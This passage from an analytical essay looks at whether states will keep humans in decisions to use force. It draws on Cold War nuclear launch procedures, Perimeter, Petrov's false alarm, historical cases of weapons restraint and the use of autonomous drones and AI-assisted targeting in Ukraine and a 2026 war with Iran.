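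The restriction was still in place in 2017. The army had also increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's identifications. But it had not made training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests. Hawley nevertheless supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm crews who insist on checking everything.

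### Weapons that searched for targets

The United States has also withdrawn or abandoned weapons that could search for targets on their own. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service in 1982 with a range of several hundred miles. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a crew fired it in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance before the ship's expected position, the missile began to weave from side to side, searching for enemy radar signals and using its own radar to find a ship and lock on.

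The missile was slow, at about three-quarters of the speed of sound, and would have needed half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction. It could then be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,500 square kilometres, which might also contain other ships.

The U.S. Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994 and converted it to strike targets on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The U.S. Naval Institute says the missile's career was short for practical reasons, because the fleet could not identify and target ships so far away and the ships could move before the missile arrived. The Soviet navy, its main intended target, was also in decline by then. Fear of hitting the wrong ship is partly a moral concern, but it is also a good reason to doubt that a weapon works.

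The navy later returned to the idea. In 2016 it asked for $434 million to begin modifying 245 Tomahawks to attack ships, according to CSIS. By then, operators could redirect newer Tomahawks in flight by satellite link. Better communications had made it possible to attack distant ships while relying less on the missile to search alone.

The air force's LOCAAS (Low Cost Autonomous Attack System) was a small jet-powered munition that Lockheed Martin developed in the 1990s and early 2000s. It was meant to fly over an area, scan the ground with a laser and attack vehicles whose shapes it recognised. The air force never put it into service.

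LOCAAS is not a clear case of moral restraint. Tight budgets, competing projects or unreliable target recognition can end a programme even if nobody objects to autonomy. The United States could also manage without LOCAAS, because its piloted aircraft could already attack the same vehicles with guided bombs.

### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, published interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers about how they had planned to respond to a missile attack. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said satellites could detect a launch almost at once, but officers would not consider an attack confirmed until radars tracked the missiles about 14 minutes before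 impact. Soviet missiles needed a minute to get ready, and an order took 13 seconds to reach them, which left Soviet leaders nearly 13 minutes to decide.

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having even less time, just six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Finding advisers can take up much of that time. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published in Arms Control Today, reports that officials often failed to reach key advisers during exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others. In a sudden crisis, the president might be able to talk only to the head of Strategic Command.

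A state can gain time by waiting out an attack and retaliating with whatever survives. The alternative is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. This lets the state use missiles that the enemy might otherwise destroy, but a false alarm could start a war.

In the late 1960s, a Soviet commission considered whether to launch missiles on warning of an attack or wait, and it recommended waiting. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives two reasons: American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late to leave much time for a decision. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union moved towards a policy of launching during an attack, but only once nuclear weapons had begun exploding on its territory.

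Soviet procedure also divided the decision into stages. In peacetime, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm looked genuine, the leaders could send a preliminary command that connected the system. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions before asking for a launch order, and the leaders could still refuse. The leaders could therefore react quickly to a warning without committing to war.

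Some dispute that the Soviet Union intended to wait. Korobushin said his main aim was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike as the main option in Soviet doctrine. Podvig agrees that the system technically allowed launch on warning, so the dispute is mostly about whether leaders would have used that option. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way.

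### The 1983 false alarm

The best-known test of the Soviet missile-warning system came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and, according to *Army of None*, the country was on alert for retaliation. That night, a new satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Checks of the computers found nothing wrong.

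Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He could see no launch in the satellite images, and he did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. He also knew the system was new and unreliable. Investigators later found that its software had misinterpreted a signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks it is an exaggeration to say, as many accounts do, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Senior officers had dealt with false alarms before and would probably have recognised this one. Even if they had believed it, their next step would have been the preliminary command. On this view, many people and a slow procedure prevented war, rather than one man's judgement.

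Petrov used information that the sensors didn't provide, and a calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but gives one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Now suppose that in one week of a crisis the chance of an attack is 5 per cent and the chance of a false alarm is 2 per cent. An alarm that week is real about 71 per cent of the time (5 divided by 7), although the screen looks the same. Software could do this calculation, but someone would have to supply the probability of an attack, which is a political judgement.

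Other Soviet officers were just as sceptical. In 1978, someone demonstrating a radar to a visiting party official ran a training programme without warning headquarters, which sent a false alarm of a Chinese attack to the General Staff. Another command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed.

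Human control was worth having in the Soviet case because officers had learned to doubt their warning system, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust theirs. A more reliable warning system would give fewer false alarms, but it could also make the people in charge less willing to question one with serious consequences.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had another reason to automate nuclear launch. If an attack killed its leaders, there might be nobody left to order retaliation. The Soviets therefore built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets fly over the country, they send launch orders directly to the remaining missiles, even if the usual lines of command no longer work.

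In a crisis, the leaders could authorise a protected command post to use Perimeter. It could act only if sensors detected nuclear explosions and it had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. Whether a person then had to decide to launch is disputed.

Blair (1993) revealed the system to a wide audience in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, relying on interviews with the people who designed and operated it. Hines and colleagues recorded several Soviet accounts. *Cold War Interviews*, from the same project, includes one by Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer. *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, in the Citizen, reports the account of Valery Yarynich, a specialist in Soviet nuclear command.

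| Witness | Did a person have to decide? |
|---|---|
| Korobushin (1992) | No. Sensors could trigger the launch of all remaining missiles, but the system was on only in a crisis |
| Danilevich (1992) | Yes. Planners considered automatic launch but rejected it as too dangerous |
| Viktor Surikov, a designer (1993) | Yes. His team designed an automatic trigger, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
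| Blair (1993) | Apparently not. A small team carried out mechanical steps and machines did the rest |
| Yarynich | Yes. Officers at the command post had to authorise the launch |

Surikov added that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin, the main Soviet witness for an automatic system, may therefore have been the person who stopped it. Danilevich was also not entirely consistent. Shortly before saying planners had rejected automatic launch, he described rockets giving a signal for "automatic use" of the remaining weapons after a massive attack.

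Some of the confusion comes from treating the delivery of a launch order and the decision to give it as one function. Perimeter delivers the order automatically, because it can launch missiles without any action by the crews at their silos, but a person may still have to decide to give the order. RAND calls the system, also known as Dead Hand, an automated system that allows launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That would be true even if a few officers in a bunker made the final decision.

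A 1985 document is probably the best evidence that the Soviet military kept humans in the decision to retaliate. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes the document, in which Oleg Belyakov, a senior Communist Party official for military industry, complains that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy it was on. Belyakov would hardly have complained if such a system already existed. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces never operated in a fully automatic mode, although he says it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the command post had.

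Those officers would have had very little basis for refusing. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three people waiting underground. If they had lost contact with their government and sensors had reported nuclear explosions, they would have formally kept control but could have learned little about what had happened outside.

Perimeter may nevertheless have made a mistaken launch less likely. Yarynich argued that leaders who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait instead of firing at once, knowing that someone could retaliate even if they died.

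The United States dealt with the same danger partly by authorising some military commanders to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and detected nuclear explosions. Blair says such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They kept people in the decision but increased the number who could start a nuclear war.

Perimeter still exists, and former Russian missile commander Viktor Yesin has said it has even improved, according to Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. He did not explain what had changed.

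### Promises of human control

Nuclear states have recently begun to promise that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements up to July 2026. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

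The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026, promising a human in the loop "in all cases". At the same round of treaty talks, Russia said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But in 2024 it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has also supported the principle. The association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

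The American, British and French promise covers the information that leaders receive, while the statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision. A state could therefore let AI judge whether an attack was under way, leave the president to approve a response, and still comply with the Biden-Xi statement. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from a Stockholm peace research institute, finds that states have no shared definition of human control and that some national positions remain unclear. The promises also include no way to check that states keep them.

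Public promises to keep humans in these decisions are weak evidence that governments would give up a real advantage, because no government is known to have abandoned a planned system to make one. The promises could still help officials who oppose automation later, since a president who wanted it would have to break a promise made in public.

### Why people kept the launch decision

Ship and vehicle defences support the argument from speed. Several armed forces automated the decision, and kept it automated, where people could not physically act in time. Thirteen minutes is very little time to decide whether to start a nuclear war, but it is enough for a person to give an order. The fact that states have kept people in nuclear launch decisions therefore doesn't show that they will keep people in decisions that take half a second.

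Akhromeev's rejection of an automatic nuclear trigger shows that fear of a rival need not lead to full automation. He became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so he made the decision at a tense point in the Cold War. The United States had begun deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany the year before, and Soviet officials feared that these could kill the leadership in Moscow with very little warning. The military had a design for the trigger, senior civilians had approved it, and no treaty prohibited it. Even so, no country is known to have put a fully automatic nuclear launch system into service. Secrecy makes this less certain, since for years few people outside the Soviet Union knew about Perimeter.

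Secure retaliatory forces are probably an important part of the explanation. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and expects 100 to survive an attack. If 100 are enough to deter the enemy, launching early saves 900 more but adds little deterrence, and it risks starting a war by mistake. A ship under attack, by contrast, may not survive to fire if it waits too long.

Soviet planners reasoned similarly. Podvig cites a document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, but that the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. He argues that Soviet forces were therefore not under pressure to launch their missiles before losing them. When an interviewer suggested to Danilevich that an automatic system could at least have defended the country, he answered that the Soviet Union could rely on submarines and mobile missiles, and that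 a tenth of the original force would be enough. He also said that faster missiles and better warning had given leaders more time to consult each other, the same benefit Scharre expects from automated detection.

However, secure forces can't be the whole explanation. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively, and that they preferred to strike first. If he was right, they rejected the automatic trigger despite feeling vulnerable. The reason Danilevich gave was that it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Political control probably mattered too. Soviet procedure almost certainly did not let even the country's leader order a launch alone, so the Communist Party had little reason to give that power to a machine.

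Leaders also seem to have found the decision frightening. Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether it was only an exercise.

AI could weaken the protection that secure forces provide. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to help states find submarines and mobile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A small nuclear power that expected to lose its whole arsenal in a first strike would have much less reason to wait than the Soviet Union did.

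## Did states give up only the weapons they did not need?

The Soviet Union could refuse an automatic nuclear trigger partly because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. Sweden expected American help, Nixon could threaten nuclear retaliation instead of germ warfare, and the Pentagon had ballistic missiles for the missions planned for Pluto. A sceptic can find a similar explanation for nearly every case of restraint, and conclude that states give up only weapons that are useless, redundant or too expensive. If so, we can learn nothing from these examples about a weapon that wins wars, which many officials expect AI to be.

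### The argument from gas

ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay by the historian Bret Devereaux, argues that states gave up gas because their best armies did not need it. These armies rely on well-trained small units that hide, spread out and move fast. Gas does little for them, partly because it slows their own advance. A mask and suit that cost less than a rifle can protect a soldier from gas, but not from a one-ton bomb. In 1995 a cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo's crowded subway and killed about a dozen people, so an army would need tons of it to cause mass casualties in the open.

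Devereaux judges gas by how much more it achieves than the weapon an army would otherwise use, not by whether it has any effect. For a rich army, ordinary explosives are cheaper and better. Iraq in the 1980s and Syria's government more recently turned to gas because their armies were weak and had poor alternatives. The United States and Russia have refused to join the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, yet both agreed to destroy their gas. Devereaux concludes that "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway".

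Part of this argument is circular. Devereaux finds it hard to believe that Stalin would have held back a war-winning weapon with the Germans outside Moscow, and infers that gas was not one. Like Hammes's rule, this reasoning allows no counterexample, because it treats giving up a weapon as proof that the weapon was useless. Devereaux's figures on masks and casualties avoid this problem because they do not depend on who later used gas.

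### What the armed services said beforehand

It is fairer to judge a weapon's value by what the armed services said about it before the decision. They were divided over gas. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, reject the rule that states ban only useless weapons, because military establishments often assessed gas favourably. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to limit gas in the same way as explosives. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, instead pushed through a treaty clause that banned it completely. The treaty never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol was based on that clause.

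The war in the Pacific offers a better test, because Japan could hardly retaliate. In 1945 *Time* magazine reported a consensus among military thinkers that pouring gas into cave defences would save Allied lives. That May, General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked President Truman to let troops use it against soldiers in caves and bunkers who refused to surrender. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy of using gas only in retaliation.

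But the war ended three months later, and heavy casualties in an invasion of Japan might have reopened the question. American leaders also applied their scruples selectively. By August Marshall was asking how many atomic bombs would be ready to support the invasion.

Judging a weapon's usefulness in hindsight can be misleading even without circular reasoning. Armies usually improve a new weapon and learn where it works best, but the taboo on gas interrupted this process (American Legion, 2013). So gas may look less useful today partly because armies held back. Governments can also deliberately play down a weapon's value. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says that secret American trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, and suggests that Nixon renounced them partly to persuade poorer countries that such weapons had little military value.

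Opinions from the time have weaknesses too. Armed services exaggerate the value of weapons to win funding, as MacKenzie found with missile guidance, and they change their minds, as Jonter found with Swedish officers and the bomb. But the National Security Archive's *INR’s Nuclear Watch, 1959-1967* (2016) shows that Sweden's supreme commander, Torsten Rapp, kept asking for money for nuclear weapons research in the mid-1960s, after the prime minister had privately decided against a bomb.

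### Ten cases compared

The second column gives the weapon's value as people judged it at the time, mainly in the armed services.

| Case | Value as judged then | Rival pursuing it? | Substitute? | Fear of retaliation? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish bomb | High in 1954, divided by 1965 | Yes | Partial: conventional forces and expected American help | Yes: a bomb might attract an attack | Since 1968 |
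| South African bombs | Doubtful by 1988 | Soviet Union had them, but was leaving the region | Yes: conventional forces | Little | Since 1991 |
| Pluto | Divided | None known in 1964 | Yes: ballistic missiles | Little | Since 1964 in the United States |
| Neutron bomb | High | Tested, reportedly not produced | Partial: ordinary nuclear shells | Some | 3 years |
| Gas in Europe, Second World War | Divided | Yes | Yes: explosives | Strong | The whole war |
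| Gas in the Pacific, 1945 | High against caves | Japan had used it in China | Partial: flamethrowers and explosives | Little | Until the war ended |
| American biological weapons | Divided | Yes, secretly | Yes: nuclear weapons | Little | Since 1969 |
| Missile defence | Divided | Yes | Yes: threat of nuclear retaliation | Yes: the rival might build more missiles | 30 years |
| Landmines near Russia | Modest at first, high after 2022 | Yes | Partial: other weapons and terrain | Little | 13 to 22 years |
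| Automatic nuclear launch | Divided | None known | Yes: officers who could give the order | Accidents were the main fear | About 40 years |

The most convincing answer to the sceptic would be a case in which a state gave up a weapon for decades even though its officers rated it highly, a threatening rival was pursuing it, and nothing else could replace it. None of the ten cases meets all these conditions. Sweden comes closest, but the American help its officers expected was a partial substitute. Landmines began to meet most of the conditions after Russia invaded Ukraine, and five of Russia's neighbours then left the ban.

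Chance could explain part of this gap. Suppose that, of all the weapons states consider, officers rate half highly, a rival is pursuing half, and a fifth have no substitute. If these features are independent, one weapon in 20 has all three. Ten cases of restraint would then include no such weapon about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), even if states gave up those weapons as readily as any others.

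In other cases, states had no good substitute for a weapon, and they went ahead with it. Germany had no other good way to cut Britain's sea routes, so its submarines sank merchant ships without warning. The Soviet Union built a nuclear bomb after the United States had used two. These cases make it more likely that, as the sceptic argues, states do not give up weapons they cannot replace.

The sceptic's claim that every abandoned weapon was useless is weaker. CNAS calls it "oversimplified", although it agrees that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. It cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who finds that weapons are hard to ban when they are the only means to a particular goal. A weapon can be very useful without being the only means. Governments can also provide substitutes, as the United States did when it protected its allies or put missiles on submarines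 that were hard for an enemy to find.

### Keeping a weapon without using it

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence of restraint with a weapon that had no equal. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Indochina in those years, and its leaders considered using the bomb more than once but did not use it. Price and Tannenwald attribute this restraint partly to a growing sense that nuclear weapons were disproportionate, and partly to a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military effect, the views of allies, and luck.

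No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. The United States has not faced defeat in a war for its own survival in that time, so its restraint remains untested in the hardest case. It also kept its bombs and built thousands more. States seem to find it easier to leave a decisive weapon unused than to live without it. An armed force might similarly own drones that can attack without approval and still require an operator to approve each attack.

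### The weapons nobody remembers

In Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people underestimate how often states hold back, because unbuilt weapons leave little trace while people remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties. His list includes radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. He thinks states have shown more restraint than one would expect from their rational interests, and more than people at the time often expected.

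Restraint could look much rarer than it was if the weapons that governments dropped are more often forgotten than the ones they built. Suppose governments considered 200 weapons, built 100 and dropped 100. If historians know about 90 of the weapons built but only 30 of those dropped, they will find restraint in 30 of 120 cases, or a quarter, when the true share was half.

However, the forgotten cases may do little to answer the sceptic. A weapon that an armed service badly wanted usually leaves a record in budgets, prototypes and bitter memoirs. Weapons that left no such record are more likely to be ones that nobody minded losing, except where secrecy hid the dispute.

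Maas's list also includes cases in which nobody chose to hold back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. These are good examples of slow technological change, but they show little about governments that want a weapon and decide against it.

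### Temptations outside the armed forces

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases of restraint in any field. A case qualifies only if someone had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Restraint out of fear of retaliation would not count, so the criteria exclude much of the military record.

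The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases. The estimates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | When resistance began | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, when scientists proposed it | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
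| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
| Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | 1974 | Ethics boards risk blame for approving a bad trial but get little credit for a good one |

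AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from these cases that social norms can be very strong when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have stayed in business. It also concludes that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young, but that their restraint can depend on a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

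Blocking a technology's use can also slow its development. Nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Restrictions on autonomous weapons may have the same effect, since an army that never lets its drones attack on their own will learn less about how they behave. But it could still run trials on a test range, and civilian software would continue to improve.

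AI Impacts says the biggest reason for doubt is that it is unclear who was really tempted. For example, cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people a little, but the company that builds the power station cannot charge them for it. The lack of a dangerous rival is a more serious problem for the argument about autonomy. Italy could close its nuclear power stations without fearing that France would use French ones to defeat it in a war. The project lists weapons among its plausible cases but has not investigated them.

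### Looking for successes

People who hope to show that restraint is possible collect examples of it. AI Impacts begins by searching for possible cases of restraint, which is a sensible way to learn how restraint works but cannot show how often it fails. Campaigners have a stronger incentive to choose successes. Human Rights Watch (2016), for example, cited past disarmament treaties as evidence that a ban on fully autonomous weapons was achievable and would be effective.

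The CNAS sample is better because it includes failed attempts at arms control as well as successful ones. Of the 44 entries in its summary, 29 are at least partial successes. Another 12 failed, were short-lived or later collapsed, and the outcomes of the other three, all ancient prohibitions, are unknown.

Those figures still make arms control look more successful than it was. Several of the successes cover places where few states wanted weapons, such as the Moon, Antarctica and the seabed. CNAS also counts Tokugawa Japan's control of firearms as a success lasting about 250 years, although guns remained common in the countryside. It counts the neutron bomb as a success too, although the United States built several hundred. The list also leaves out the many weapons that no government tried to limit.

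Some weapons that states gave up have been forgotten, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. Researchers also go looking for successful cases of restraint, which makes it look more common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the historical record can't be used to reliably estimate the probability that states will hold back from the next weapon.

### How much of the inevitability claim survives

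Unconditional inevitability assumes that states adopt useful weapons whatever their governments decide. One good counterexample disproves that rule, regardless of either bias, and Sweden's decision against the bomb is one. A sceptic may reply that Sweden did not need the bomb because it expected American help. But then the claim is only that states adopt weapons for which they have no substitute, and governments can work on providing substitutes. Someone who still thinks autonomy is unconditionally inevitable has to explain why AI is different from earlier weapons.

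Conditional inevitability is harder to dismiss. American restraint over biological weapons is evidence against it, but the United States had nuclear weapons to rely on. None of the ten cases shows a state holding back alone for decades from a weapon that its enemy had and that nothing else could replace.

### From bombs to software

Restraint is harder with AI than with most of these weapons. Maas notes that earlier projects often took many years of work before anyone could profit from them, and that a single institution often controlled them. AI makes money at every stage, and many companies develop it. CNAS compares a promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But governments of that period did agree to limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, so a state could reject one military use of AI while accepting others.

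Biological weapons are probably the closest match to military AI in how hard they are to control, because civilian laboratories use much of the same knowledge and equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will be even harder to check, since software is intangible and changes quickly. The biological weapons ban also benefited from many officers' view that germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle. Limits on autonomy may lack that advantage, because an automatic mode could help a unit within seconds.

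*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they all agree that they should. Smaller countries are rapidly acquiring AI chips, and companies are publishing efficient ways to train models across computers in different places. The warning is about the most powerful systems. A program that recognises vehicles for a drone needs far less computing power, so controls on large collections of chips would do little to stop it.

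How quickly a state could abandon restraint may matter even more. A state that has given up a weapon may need years to start making it, as Finland expects to with mines. Reagan, by contrast, needed only one order to reverse Carter's decision on the neutron bomb, just over three years after Carter made it. Restraint would be similarly easy to reverse for a drone that needs only a software update to attack without approval.

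Automatic nuclear launch resembles AI autonomy most closely in that it would let a machine decide to fire. The Soviet military had a workable design for an automatic trigger but did not use it, so militaries do not always deploy what they can build. But that decision covered one system under very tight central control. For an army with 100,000 drones to follow the same rule, thousands of units would have to leave the decision to fire to humans, even when under attack.

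States can also restore human control over software quickly. After Patriot's second accident in 2003, American commanders changed their orders so that crews could not fire without specific approval. A government that regretted automating its drones could bring back the approval step just as fast, but its rivals could not easily tell that it had.

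## Is competition removing humans from decisions in today's wars and programmes?

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month in its war with Russia, and drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. Both armies are short of soldiers and copy each other quickly. If competition is taking people out of decisions to attack, the change should appear first in this war.

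### Steering the last kilometre

Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video. They need a radio link, which the enemy tries to jam. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so jamming works best close to the jammer. Suppose the pilot and a jammer on the target transmit at equal power, and the pilot is 10 km from the drone. When the drone is 1 km from the target, the jamming signal it receives is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. At 100 metres, it is 10,000 times as strong. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

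Engineers have written software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a vehicle, and the drone keeps following it even if it loses its link to the pilot. A person has still chosen the vehicle and approved the attack, so the weapon has a human in the loop although nobody steers it at the end. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as already routine in Ukraine.

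The best-known estimate of how much this guidance helps comes from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which put the hit rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for drones that guide themselves at the end of the flight. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and hit rates vary a lot with the weather, the pilot and the enemy's jammers, but even a much smaller improvement would matter. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs on average 6.7 manually controlled drones for each hit, or 1.3 with the guidance. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

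Human reaction time has little to do with this. A drone flying at 100 km per hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and pilots steer well over that distance when the link holds. Since 2024 both armies have also flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot interrupt, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and sometimes snags, but it is one of the most successful answers to jamming and gives both armies an alternative to autonomy.

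### Drones that choose their own targets

There is much less evidence that drones in Ukraine select targets themselves. The main candidate is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is the closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

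It is hard to tell whether people are still choosing the targets, partly because the evidence often comes from wreckage. Investigators can recover a drone's camera, computer and software and work out what it was able to do, but they usually can't tell whether its crew had picked the target before losing contact. The same uncertainty has prolonged an argument over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya's civil war. A United Nations report in 2021 described it attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this.

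Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows how target selection can be split between people and software. Operators selected the final groups of targets. If a drone lost its signal, its software could adjust the flight path, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drones were probably semi-autonomous because operators had selected the groups, even if software helped determine which aircraft in a group each drone hit.

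In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that, according to activists, fully autonomous weapons have been used in select instances but not rolled out widely. That is probably the fairest description of the war so far. Activists who oppose these weapons have no obvious reason to play down their spread, though they have no access to either army's records.

Jamming explains why drones steer themselves much better than it explains why they would choose their own targets. A drone sent against a fuel depot needs only coordinates. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type long-range drones in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, and it could aim most of the drones at fixed places without software to choose among targets. A drone sent against a truck that its pilot can see needs only to follow that truck. Software has to choose the target when it is moving and beyond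 any reliable link, for example on a supply road far behind the front. Those targets are valuable, so there is real pressure to let software choose them, but they account for a fraction of the missions.

Labour is a broader source of pressure. CSIS estimates that a typical strike with one FPV drone takes three to six people: pilots, an operator who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software that let the same crew handle five drones would be worth having even if it made strikes no faster. It would not necessarily replace the commander, who is only one of the people involved and whose part takes little of the time.

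Both armies have also automated a good deal of work above the level of individual drones. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now merges satellite images, drone video, acoustic sensor data and reports from civilians, and helps units tell friendly drones from hostile ones. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. Developers have added tools to both systems one at a time, as units asked for ways to solve immediate problems, without a plan to remove people from decisions.

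CSIS writes that Russia has none of the West's ethical or regulatory limits. If that is right, and if letting machines choose targets gave a decisive advantage, the V2U should have spread very fast in the 22 months after it appeared, but it apparently hasn't. The most likely reasons are cost and unreliable target recognition, and better software could remove both.

### Target lists in the Iran war

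In the American war against Iran that began early in 2026, automation mattered most in planning strikes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. American forces also rely on the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence and helps staff find targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which an army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

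Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. A defence official told NOTUS much the same. Neither said who approved particular strikes or how long those people spent on each decision.

A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 25 officers had divided them equally around the clock, each officer would have had 36 minutes per attack; five officers would have had about seven minutes. Officers may also have approved many of the targets before the war began, with weeks to consider them. The pace of the bombing therefore doesn't prove that approval was hasty, and outsiders can't tell how much judgement went into the decisions without knowing how many officers reviewed the targets and when.

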